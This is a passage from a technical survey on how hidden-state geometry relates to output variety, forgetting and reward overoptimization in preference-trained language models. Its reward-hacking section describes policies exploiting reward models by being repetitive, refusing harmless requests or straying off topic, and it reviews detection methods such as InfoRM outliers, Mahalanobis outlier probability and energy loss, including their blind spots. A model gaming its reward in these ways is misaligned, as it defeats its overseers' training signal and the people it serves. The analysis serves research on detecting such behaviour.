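Neither mean cosine similarity nor effective rank registers any of this. Multiplying every hidden state by 3 triples the vectors' lengths but leaves the angles between them unchanged. Every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix grows by a factor of 9, so the shares $p_i$ stay the same, and with them the participation ratio, stable rank and IsoScore. Even CKA between the old and new hidden states is exactly 1. Training could produce this change by tripling the gains and biases in the final normalization layer. (Multiplying the hidden states before that layer would have almost no effect, because normalization removes the scale.)

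Tripling the scores has the same effect as dividing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, by three. If post-training did nothing else, sampling at three times the temperature would restore the old distribution. Existing experiments test this only loosely. In Liu's test of Qwen3-14B on 50 questions, the share of questions with a single cluster of answers fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5, so this increase recovered only part of the variety.

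Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, found that when they raised the temperature of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the loss in quality outweighed the benefit of the extra variety. This doesn't rule out rescaling, since returning to the base model's distribution would also bring back its weaker answers.

Liu found direct evidence that predictions become sharper during preference training. In the Zephyr chain, the average entropy per token was 1.18 nats in the base model, 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO. Hidden states with larger norms could cause this, but so could hidden states that align better with the unembedding rows of the likely tokens. Researchers would have to record the norms to distinguish the two explanations, and the usual geometric statistics discard them.

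### Rank up, variety down

Li and colleagues found that effective rank on web texts rose during DPO in the Tülu chain they measured. Fortier and colleagues found that the answers of Tülu 3 models became slightly more alike, so by these measures rank and variety moved in opposite directions.

The results are compatible, because a model's representations of web texts can spread out over more directions while its answers to each prompt converge and its predictions sharpen. But the experiments don't show that this happened. The two groups used different texts, and Liu's character-based measure shows slightly more variety after Tülu's later stages. The experiments do show that a rise in effective rank on web text doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its variety.

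The reverse inference is no more reliable. During Tülu's RLVR stage, pass@256 fell along with the rank of the model's representations of web texts, but this was only one run, and RLVR slightly increased the variety of answers from Olmo 3's Think models.

### Hidden states of sampled answers

A few studies measure hidden states on several answers to the same prompt. In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many different answers a model considers for a prompt. They built 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly allows more answers than the other, such as "Name a land animal" and "What is the fastest land animal?". For each prompt they sampled ten answers and calculated EigenScore, the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix of the answers' hidden states. They then checked how often the broader prompt had the higher score, which would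 happen half the time by chance.

| Score | Accuracy over five models |
|---|---|
| EigenScore, last token, last layer | 49% to 57% |
| EigenScore, average over tokens and layers | 59% to 72% |
| EigenScore, separate sentence encoder | 59% to 75% |
| Similarity of wording | 52% to 67% |

Hidden states contain information about variety, but EigenScore can use hardly any of it from the last token's hidden state, the position Li and colleagues use for web texts. Averaging the hidden states over the answer works better, but overall no better than giving the finished text to a separate encoder. Both methods require sampled answers, so measuring hidden states this way saves little effort.

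EigenScore also rises when answers move farther apart in the same proportions, because a determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, whereas effective rank stays the same. The experiment compares prompts within instruction-tuned models and doesn't test whether the score falls from one checkpoint to the next as a model collapses. The correct ranking of each pair also depends on how many answers a prompt should allow. If a model has collapsed to one land animal, a score that accurately reflects this counts as an error.

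Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, provide stronger evidence of a link, because they intervened on the spread of the hidden states. They represented each answer by its average last-layer hidden state $h$, reduced to 512 dimensions, and scored its novelty relative to earlier answers $h_1, \dots, h_k$:

$$\text{novelty}(h) = h^\top\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h$$

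The constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. If $\lambda = 1$ and the first nine answers have the same hidden state of length 1, a tenth copy scores 0.1, while an answer with a perpendicular hidden state of the same length scores 1.

They first used this score to pick a varied subset from a large pool of answers. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved efficiency, measured by how many answers had to be checked before a correct one was found, by more than 50% on four mathematics and coding tasks. As in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, averaging over tokens worked much better than using the last token, here by more than a factor of two.

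They then added novelty to the reward during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On AIME 2024 competition problems, this model solved as many problems with 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256. So rewarding spread among the hidden states of answers to the same prompt can preserve useful variety. But this doesn't establish that preference training reduces variety by shrinking that spread, and the novelty score isn't an effective rank.

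In *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the effective rank of an answer's hidden states as a measure of exploration, and changes in that rank over the course of the answer as a measure of how the model refines its reasoning. Their method adjusts the training signal according to both measures. On the project page for an earlier version, *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, they report gains in single-attempt accuracy and pass@k with several models, using GRPO and PPO.

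The rank of a single answer measures how much its tokens differ from one another, so a model that writes the same long, wide-ranging solution every time would still score highly. The project page also reports an effective rank for the whole dataset, which rose along with validation scores during GRPO. This statistic combines different problems, so it can rise while the answers to each problem become identical, as in the example with 100 directions. The improvement in pass@k is more relevant evidence of variety, but it can't be attributed to effective rank alone because the method also rewards refinement.

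Related methods use other spectral measures as training signals. *ReLaX* uses the dispersion of hidden-state dynamics to guide exploration, and *Stable Rank as Intrinsic Reward Signal* (2025) rewards answers for their stable rank.

Training can also reduce spread on purpose. The method in *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards correct solutions to the same problem for having similar hidden states at a chosen position, so that different lines of reasoning lead to one shared representation of the decision. In a model trained this way, a fall in within-prompt rank would mean that training was working as intended, and the text of the solutions could still vary.

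### What a fair test would record

A useful experiment would sample perhaps 50 answers to each of several hundred prompts from both an SFT checkpoint and its DPO successor, then pass every answer through both models. This crossed design separates changes in the text from changes in the representations. If the DPO model's answers have a lower within-prompt rank than the SFT model's in both models, the difference comes from the text, and one could detect it with a sentence encoder. If the SFT model's answers also have a lower rank in the DPO model than in the SFT model, the DPO model represents the same texts as more alike.

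For each combination, researchers should subtract each prompt's mean hidden state before calculating effective rank, and report the total within-prompt variance as well. Ten answers to one prompt can span at most nine directions after centering, so every checkpoint must have the same number of answers. Researchers should use both the last token's hidden state and the average over the answer's tokens, because the last token performed poorly in both experiments that compared them. The lengths of the final hidden states and the entropy per token would show whether the predictions had merely become sharper.

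Measuring the variety of the answers themselves requires at least two metrics, one for wording and one for meaning. Ahmed and Elafifi chose a separate encoder because they think a generator's own hidden states separate answers more by surface form than by meaning. If they are right, a model that tells one story in different words could keep a high within-prompt rank throughout mode collapse. Comparing answers of similar length would avoid the problem in Liu's results, and a separate calculation for correct answers would show whether the model had lost good alternatives or only mistakes.

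Sampling from every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Instead, answers could be sampled once from the SFT model, and each later checkpoint would need only forward passes over those same texts. Unlike a corpus of web pages, this set would contain many answers to each prompt, so it could show whether the model's representations of them were becoming more alike.

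## Forgetting and the drift of representations

Forgetting is a change from an earlier version of a model, so it is natural to look for it by measuring how far the hidden states have moved, using CKA or another measure of drift. A change in effective rank or mean cosine similarity shows only that the hidden states' overall shape has changed. The evidence so far favours drift as a predictor of forgetting, but almost none of it comes from preference training.

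### Losing an ability without losing rank

Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states and sees four equally common kinds of text, at $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The first coordinate, $x$, encodes whether a statement is true, and the second, $y$, whether it is formal. A later layer judges truth by the sign of the first coordinate and is always right. Training then rotates every hidden state by an angle $\theta$ but leaves the later layer as it was. That layer now reads

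$$x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta$$

At 30 degrees this is $0.87x - 0.5y$. Its sign still depends on $x$, so the model makes no mistakes. At 60 degrees it is $0.5x - 0.87y$. Its sign then depends only on $y$, so the model's judgements of truth are no better than chance. Both eigenvalues are 1 throughout, so effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank all stay at 2.

CKA is unaffected by rotations, so it can't detect this loss either. The cosine between each text's old and new hidden states falls to 0.5 after a 60-degree rotation, but it would fall just as far if the later layer had rotated to match and the model had lost nothing. In both cases, a newly trained probe could still read the information perfectly.

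Conversely, effective rank can fall without any loss of ability. If training shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth of its size, effective rank drops from 2 to about 1.06, but the sign of that coordinate still shows whether a text is formal. The model loses this ability only if noise obscures the smaller signal.

### How much DPO makes models forget

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measures how DPO on Anthropic-HH changes two chat models' average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, coding and mathematics. Training on all the harmlessness data lowered the average from 76.9 to 71.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 81.5 to 80.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. Training on a random 5% of the pairs lowered Llama's average by only 1.1 points, so much of its loss was probably due to the amount of training.

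How much a model forgets also depends on which preference pairs it is trained on. For each pair, Kim and colleagues calculated how much more probable one answer was than the other, per token, under the starting model. They then sorted the pairs into five equal groups by a risk score that rises with this gap, whichever answer is more probable. Llama's benchmark score fell by 0.1 points after training on the lowest-risk group and by 3.5 after training on the highest-risk group, from which it also learned the least about the preferences. They attribute the forgetting to larger changes in the model's parameters, but they measured only benchmark scores, not hidden states.

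The effect of preference tuning on earlier learning also varies in other studies. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a preference stage lowered the average score on six benchmarks by 0.008, compared with 0.063 for the continued pretraining before it, but half of the preference data was general material that helped prevent forgetting. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports that when a model goes through several rounds of DPO with different preferences, later rounds can weaken what it learned earlier, leave it unchanged or strengthen it.

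Some of this forgetting may be a change in how models answer. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO, KTO and another variant lowered accuracy on commonsense questions. Some tuned models discussed the options without choosing one, or replied "Sorry, I don't know", so the knowledge may not have been lost. A method that rotates the weights avoided the drop, which suggests that rotation isn't harmful as long as the rest of the model can still use the result.

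### Falling rank and later learning

The strongest claim for effective rank concerns a related problem, in which a model loses its ability to learn new things. Liu and colleagues propose that a model with concentrated hidden states learns its next task less well. They report putting Qwen2.5-1.5B through a series of SFT stages and, after each one, training the checkpoint on an unseen task for a fixed budget. The "refresh" in the last row is a short extra round of general SFT.

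| Checkpoint | Effective rank divided by width | CKA with the base model | Score on the later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 1.00 | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 0.71 | 0.93 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics SFT | 0.66 | 0.86 | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 0.63 | 0.80 | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 0.58 | 0.72 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | 0.64 | 0.78 | 65.2 |

Rank and later learning fall and recover together, but so does CKA, so we can't tell from these six rows whether low rank or distance from the base model made the later task harder. The table gives no uncertainties, although the paper says its core runs will use three seeds. Much of the text describes a design more than results. For example, it specifies a regression to test whether rank predicts later learning better than simpler measures do, but reports no coefficients. It also says that performance on the task just trained rises at every stage, but the published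 scores fall from 67.5 to 66.9 after code SFT.

Liu and colleagues write that preference optimization increases anisotropy, and one of the planned sequences ends in DPO, but the tables report stage-by-stage results only for SFT.

The rank values are surprisingly high. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 dimensions, so a value of 0.74 means about 1,140 directions. If the eigenvalues fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the stated formula would give only 0.15. Using singular values instead of eigenvalues would give 0.78 for the same spectrum, so the calculation may have used singular values. The base model's anisotropy is also hard to reconcile with other work. The table lists it as 0.08, but Jeong found a mean cosine of 0.83 in the same model. Centering, the choice of layer or different texts could explain the gap, but the table doesn't specify the layer or whether the representations were centered.

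The theoretical argument is narrower than the claim. Liu and colleagues estimate that if a new task depends on a direction in which the hidden states have variance $\sigma_v^2$, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\sigma_v^2$. But effective rank also falls when variance grows in one unrelated direction and stays the same in all the others, and in that case the estimate predicts no need for more examples.

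### Ranking forgetful runs with CKA

Better evidence for drift comes from a different kind of model, CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and can therefore classify images in categories it was never trained to label. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) reports training CLIP further on labelled satellite images or pet photographs, without preference data. The 48 core runs covered every combination of the two datasets, full fine-tuning or LoRA, four learning rates and three seeds. Retention was CLIP's accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, a general image test, as a percentage of its original accuracy on that test.

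Xia compared several signals that need only the model's weights or a few hundred unlabelled images. The table shows each signal's rank correlation with retention. Xia added the second set of 48 runs, which used textures and traffic signs, after settling the analysis.

| Signal | Core runs | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original model | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Cosine distance between old and new embeddings | −0.92 | −0.94 |
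| Relative change in the weights | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| Change in attention entropy | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over an image. Changes in it were a poor guide to retention because the relationship between the two switched sign between groups of runs. Xia suggests that the direction of the change depends on the task, because textures fill the whole image and favour broad attention, while a traffic sign sits in one place. In the best satellite runs, full fine-tuning and LoRA both raised attention entropy by about 1%, but full fine-tuning retained 41% of CLIP's accuracy, with a CKA of 0.80, while LoRA retained 86%, with a CKA of 0.90.

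A change in effective rank may have the same weakness, since it too can go either way, but Xia didn't test it.

The correlation of 0.96 is also partly due to the wide range of runs. The highest learning rate was more than 30 times the lowest, and full fine-tuning on satellite images retained between 4% and 55% of CLIP's accuracy. Many measures could distinguish runs that differ this much. Within a single dataset and method, CKA's average correlation was 0.79. The data are also insufficient to show that CKA is better than embedding distance or weight change. Among satellite runs with nearly the best accuracy on the new task, selecting by CKA gave a run that retained 50%, selecting by embedding distance gave one that retained 57%, and selecting at random would have given an average of 41%.

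CKA gave an early warning, since its value after the first of six epochs already had a 0.96 correlation with final retention. Xia attributes this to the learning rate peaking early, after which the order of the runs hardly changes. A longer warm-up might make the first epoch less informative.

### New facts and their neighbours

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured how much hidden states moved together and how much they rearranged among their neighbours in language models that learned new facts through SFT. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell from 93% to 78%. Without the unknown facts, its accuracy stayed stable.

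To find the cause of the forgetting, they invented up to a million places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had plausible names such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned all of them. Learning a million plausible names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a million identifiers. So the number of new facts alone doesn't explain the forgetting.

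Partly plausible names fell in between. With 10,000 places, the four types of name had mean cosines of 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71 with real cities in the untrained model's last layer, and the resulting losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. A geometric measure therefore predicted forgetting before training began in this experiment, but it compared new material with old rather than one checkpoint with another.

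For known entities with hidden states $h_0(x)$ before training and $h_t(x)$ after $t$ steps, Kaplan and colleagues calculated

$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \cos(h_0(x), h_t(x))\big]$$

$$\text{neighbourhood change} = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big|\cos(h_t(x), h_t(x')) - \cos(h_0(x), h_0(x'))\big|$$

With 10,000 plausible names, drift in a middle layer reached 11% and neighbourhood change reached 0.07. Kaplan and colleagues then added a penalty, which they call self-distillation, on the KL divergence from an earlier snapshot of the model. With this penalty, drift stopped at about 5% and neighbourhood change at 0.02, and the model forgot much less. Random identifiers also produced about 5% drift, so some drift is harmless. They attribute the harmless drift to learning the question format.

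They conclude that under ordinary SFT the known entities rearranged rather than moving as a block. The second measure doesn't quite establish this. It is zero for a pure rotation, but adding the same vector to every hidden state raises all the cosines without rearranging anything. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean first, as CKA does, would remove this ambiguity.

Their theory also shows how a model can forget without any drift at the layer under study. It treats the model as a linear memory that looks up a country $y$ from the hidden state $k(x)$ of a place $x$. One training step on a new place $x'$ in country $a$ changes the score of $y$ for the old place by

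$$\Delta s_y(x) = \eta\,\big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)\big)\,\big(k(x') \cdot k(x)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the output row for $y$, and $\bar u$ is the average output row under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece in proportion to the similarity of their hidden states. Those hidden states stay fixed in this calculation. The model forgets because the weights that read them have changed, so only later layers would show drift.

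All of these experiments used SFT. DPO might cause the same interference when the answers are full of unfamiliar facts, but there is less reason to expect it when the preference pairs differ mainly in tone.

### KL divergence as a rival

Measuring drift may not require hidden states at all. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers have moved on the new task, as measured by

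$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Unlike the penalty in RLHF, which uses the opposite direction, this version averages over the old model's answers, so it becomes large when the model stops giving answers it used to give. It needs prompts from the new task but no tests of old abilities.

The first experiment used a small image network that had learned to recognize digits and clothing. It trained the network further on digits alone, with about 500 runs per method, and measured how much the network forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, or 93% when the divergence was computed in the direction used in RLHF. Distances between old and new activations explained only 52% to 55%. With Qwen2.5-3B, KL divergence explained 71%, but the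 comparison with activation distances covers only the image network.

That comparison doesn't rule out CKA, because raw distances between activations also include shared shifts and rotations, which CKA ignores. In a separate test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Shenfeld and colleagues used a variant of CKA restricted to texts that are close neighbours in both models. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, although both models had learned the new task about equally well. This matches the difference in forgetting, but a comparison of two methods can't show how accurately CKA would predict forgetting.

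KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), where the correlation was 0.52 across two small models, three training methods and three new tasks. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, it moved by a KL divergence of 3 and lost 14 points on other tasks. Training on its own answers to instruction-following prompts moved it by 25, but it lost only 3 points.

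KL values from different tasks may not be comparable. In this experiment they ranged from 0.4 to 1,255. Within each task, the rank correlation calculated from the published values is 1.0 for instruction following, 0.66 for general knowledge and 0.49 for arithmetic, with six trained models per task. Reinforcement learning had both the smallest KL divergence and the smallest loss in every combination of model and task. Much of the correlation therefore reflects the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT.

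Both studies used rewards for correct answers, not human preferences. But one experiment in *RL's Razor* may indicate how DPO affects forgetting. On science questions, training with a SimPO loss on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Training only on correct answers that the model had just generated caused as little forgetting as GRPO. If the same holds for human preferences, DPO on fixed pairs should cause more forgetting than PPO for the same improvement.

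An explicit KL penalty may matter less than the source of the answers. Removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of the settings Chen, Razin and colleagues tested. Kaplan and colleagues' penalty reduced forgetting substantially, but they added it to SFT, where there was much more drift to prevent.

The DPO experiment by Kim and colleagues would be a good place to compare these predictors. They sorted the same preference data separately by reference margin, answer length and vocabulary, which produced 15 training runs from one Llama checkpoint with losses between 0.1 and 3.5 points. Repeating these runs with several seeds and recording effective rank, CKA and KL divergence throughout would show which predictor ranks the losses best, and how early. The tests should count forgotten questions individually and include culture and factual knowledge, where Harmon and colleagues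 found the most forgetting from instruction tuning.

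## Reward overoptimization and outliers in representation space

Several research groups try to detect reward overoptimization, in which the reward rises but quality does not, from the geometry of hidden states. As with forgetting, most of their measures compare a trained model with the one it started from. The measures describe how a reward model represents answers, how the policy represents them, or how much the tokens within one answer differ. None of them is an effective rank or mean cosine similarity over a fixed corpus.

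### A reward model with a bottleneck

A reward model can learn to reward features that only correlate with what judges prefer. For example, if judges prefer detailed answers and detailed answers tend to be long, it may reward length. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this in *InfoRM* by limiting how much information about an answer the model can use to score it.

A standard reward model calculates the score directly from the last-layer hidden state. InfoRM adds a step in between. An encoder, which is a language model with an extra output layer, turns a prompt and answer $x$ into two lists of typically 128 numbers: means $m(x)$ and standard deviations $\tau(x)$. The model then multiplies each standard deviation by a random number from a standard normal distribution and adds the result to the mean:

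$$s = m(x) + \tau(x)\,\epsilon$$

A small network $g$ turns the vector $s$ into the reward. For a preferred answer $x_w$ and a rejected answer $x_l$, training maximizes

$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) - \beta\sum_{x \in \{x_w, x_l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The second penalizes the encoder for every coordinate of $s$ that depends on the answer, by an amount

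$$\tfrac12\big(m^2 + \tau^2 - 1 - \ln \tau^2\big)$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 incurs no penalty, but it carries no information about the answer. If a coordinate clearly separates two kinds of answers, with means of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3 nats per answer. Weighted by $\beta = 0.1$, the value that worked best, that is 0.46 per pair. Predicting the judge's preference with certainty instead of guessing reduces the loss by only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the encoder keeps such a feature only if it predicts preferences very well.

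The bottleneck therefore removes information that doesn't help predict the labels, but it can't remove a misleading feature that is predictive, as length often is. Policies trained against InfoRM still wrote much shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model, so the bottleneck seems to help with length in practice.

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in simulations with a "gold" reward model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done. In some runs, they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the preference pairs. With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, but with InfoRM both rose throughout.

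### Outliers from the SFT answers

InfoRM can also monitor a policy that trains against a different reward model. Researchers pass answers from the SFT and RLHF models through InfoRM's encoder and compare the two sets of vectors $s$. In two-dimensional plots, most of the answers that GPT-4 judged overoptimized lay well outside the cloud of SFT answers.

The 2024 paper summarizes this with an index. It clusters the RLHF answers, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT answer, and sums these distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run on helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared. However, the published pseudocode may miss scattered outliers. It uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that normally gives the same label to all points outside any cluster, and then treats those points as one more cluster. If outliers lie on opposite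 sides of the SFT cloud, their centre may fall in the middle of it and add almost nothing to the index.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with the Mahalanobis distance. For a vector $s$ and a cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations $s$ lies from the mean, taking the cloud's shape into account. Suppose the SFT answers have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along another, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. A point 3 units from the mean along the first axis has a distance of 1, which is ordinary, while a point 3 units away along the second has a distance of 6. Directions with little variance therefore count as much as those with a lot, unlike in participation ratio or stable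 rank. In a test with Llama 2 7B, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked answers from the rest, but Euclidean and cosine distance did not.

If the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if fewer than, for example, 1% of SFT answers would have a $D^2$ at least as large. They call the share of flagged answers the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

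With 128 dimensions, a typical SFT answer has a distance of about 11.3, and the 1% threshold is about 13.0. Because the gap is small, modest but widespread changes can push many answers past the threshold. If RLHF moved every answer by half a standard deviation in each dimension and changed nothing else, MOP would rise from 1% to about a third, whether the answers had become worse or just more polite.

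The 1% figure is also approximate in practice. Footnotes in the 2025 paper mention a filter that discards samples far from the centre to make the distribution look more normal, and an extra transformation of the vectors that makes hacked answers easier to tell apart.

### What counts as a hacked answer

The 2025 experiments covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 flagged answers that were severely repetitive, refused harmless requests out of caution, or strayed far from the question. In the published plots, the flagged answers consistently had larger Mahalanobis distances than other RLHF answers. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In a test with Llama 2 7B, using MOP to decide when to stop training gave better answers than training with a KL penalty.

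The paper plots its detection results but gives no error rates, so a developer can't tell how many hacked answers a given threshold would miss or how many good answers it would flag.

The labels are also narrower than the usual meaning of reward overoptimization, since they leave out flattery and confident falsehoods. They also don't depend on the reward, so a repetitive answer is labeled as hacked even if it scored badly. Repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant text are unusual in a reasonable SFT model, so it isn't surprising that they lie far from its answers in representation space. A simple count of repeated phrases and refusals might also find many of them.

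The 2024 simulations offer a better test than the runs in the detection plots, because they include a gold reward model whose score shows when quality starts to fall. Calculating MOP throughout the simulated runs would show whether it rises before the gold score falls, and whether it stays low when the proxy and gold scores both improve.

### Standard reward models lack the pattern

In the 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues also looked for outliers in the hidden states of a standard reward model. These states were more spread out than InfoRM's and had a more complicated distribution, and outliers did not reliably correspond to overoptimized answers. They concluded that their index may not work for reward models without a bottleneck. The 2025 paper repeats the comparison and restricts MOP to InfoRM's representations.

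This finding limits what we can infer from InfoRM about preference fine-tuning. The outliers appear in a separate model whose training objective pulls its representations towards a normal distribution, so they aren't evidence that overoptimization leaves outliers in the policy's hidden states, or even in those of the reward model the policy exploited. However, the comparison is visual, and a quantitative one might find a weaker signal in standard reward models.

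### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

Some of the same researchers then turned to the policy itself. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define energy loss as the difference between the hidden states that enter and leave the last layer,

$$\Delta E = \|h^{\text{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\text{out}}\|_1$$

where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. They average this over all tokens of an answer.

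Energy loss rose gradually during PPO in four models with seven or eight billion parameters, on both dialogue and summarization. In dialogue, answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked tended to show the largest increases, and the researchers report that these labels agreed with human judgements more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 could not identify hacked summaries precisely enough, so the researchers used labels from InfoRM instead. The summarization result therefore shows only that large increases in energy loss tend to coincide with InfoRM's outliers.

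The increase came mainly from a smaller norm of the output state. If all the states shrank by the same factor, effective rank and mean cosine similarity would not change, and the final normalization would remove the difference before the predictions were computed.

If the code instead records the output state after that normalization, as some common software does, energy loss means something different. The output vector's Euclidean length is then roughly fixed, so the sum of its absolute values falls when fewer coordinates account for most of that length. For example, $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(2,0,0,0)$ both have length 2, but their sums are 4 and 2. Even then, the measure differs from effective rank because it describes how each vector spreads over the model's coordinates, not how a set of vectors spreads over directions.

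Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why energy loss should accompany hacking: they argue that it limits how much an answer $Y$ can depend on the prompt $X$. The bound on their mutual information is

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[(\Delta E + \alpha)^2\big] + \ln\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the average output norm minus the average input norm. That makes $\alpha$ equal to minus the average energy loss, so the expectation is just the variance of $\Delta E$. Raising the energy loss of every answer by the same amount would leave the bound unchanged. The bound can't be right for every positive $\sigma$ either, as the theorem implies. If all answers had the same energy loss and $\sigma$ were 0.1, it would be about −1.4, but mutual information is never negative.

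The experimental evidence is stronger. The researchers reduced each answer's reward in proportion to how far its energy loss differed from the SFT model's on the same prompt. Far fewer answers were then labelled as hacked. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, human judges preferred the resulting Llama 3 8B model's answers in 49% of comparisons with a model trained with a KL penalty, and the KL model's answers in 19%.

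So restraining energy loss seems useful, but this doesn't show that a large energy loss is specific to hacking. Many penalties that hold a policy near its starting point reduce hacking, including the KL penalty in the same experiments. Energy loss also rises in ordinary PPO training, so a monitor would need a threshold that separates healthy runs from failed ones.

### Answers that disagree about the direction of improvement

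*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's hidden states to find unreliable rewards during training. The policy generates 8 or 16 answers to each prompt. The method takes the last-layer hidden state of each answer's final token and, for every pair of answers with different rewards, calculates the direction from the lower-reward answer to the higher-reward one. These directions are widely scattered, so a small network learns to map them into a space where they mostly point in similar directions.

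The method then computes $\bar v$, the average of the mapped directions $v$ over the batch, giving more weight to pairs with larger differences in reward. An answer's score is the sum of $1 - \cos(v, \bar v)$ over all pairs that include it. Before updating the policy, the method replaces the most extreme answers with other answers to the same prompt.

With Qwen3-1.7B on dialogue, a judge model's average score was 0.889 with the method and 0.835 with ordinary GRPO. On mathematics, accuracy was 40.4% with the method and 39.8% with ordinary GRPO. When the researchers corrupted 5% of the mathematics rewards, accuracy was 38.2% with the method and 37.0% without it. The answers with corrupted rewards were concentrated among those with high scores.

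On mathematics, the score partly depends on how rare a reward is. Rewards are either 0 or 1, and only answers with different rewards form pairs. If one of 16 answers is correct, it belongs to 15 pairs and each wrong answer belongs to one. The correct answer's score is then the sum of all the others, so it ranks highest for that prompt whatever the directions are. Corrupting one reward among 16 wrong answers creates the same situation, so the method can find some of these errors without using geometric information. It might also discard a rare correct solution, although Zhou and colleagues report that solutions remained varied.

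They also tried averaging over pairs instead of summing, which removes the effect of the number of pairs. Math accuracy then fell to 39.5%, slightly below ordinary GRPO.

The dialogue experiment gives another reason for caution. Rewards there are continuous, so ties should be rare and each of the eight answers belongs to seven pairs. The sum is then seven times the average, and both versions should flag the same answers unless the detection step depends on the absolute size of the scores. The final reward was 0.0848 with sums, 0.0837 with averages, and 0.0839 with ordinary GRPO. If the two versions are equivalent, the 0.0011 gap between them is random variation, and it is larger than the 0.0009 gain of the sum version over GRPO. The judge's scores show a clearer improvement, but repeated runs of both versions would be more convincing.

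The evidence for DPO is even weaker. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* links reward hacking under DPO to a disturbed arrangement of the model's neurons. Its method, RoPO, rotates the weights, which preserves the angles between neurons. The evidence for the link is mainly visual. RoPO's better results don't establish that the disturbance causes reward hacking, because restricting training to rotations also limits how the model can change in other ways.

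### Stable rank as the reward

Tang and Yang (2025), in *SR-GRPO*, treat high stable rank as a sign of a good answer and train a model to increase it. They calculate stable rank for each answer separately, from a matrix with one last-layer hidden state per token.

The stable rank is computed without centering the matrix, so it depends heavily on how similar the directions of the answer's token vectors are. If all token vectors have length 1 and their mean cosine similarity is $\bar c$, counting each vector's similarity to itself, the stable rank can be at most $1/\bar c$. With a mean cosine of 0.5, it can't exceed 2, even if the token vectors differ from one another in hundreds of directions.

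The table compares this measure with the others.

| Measure | Model that supplies the representations | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM outliers | Reward model with a bottleneck | Each answer with a set of SFT answers |
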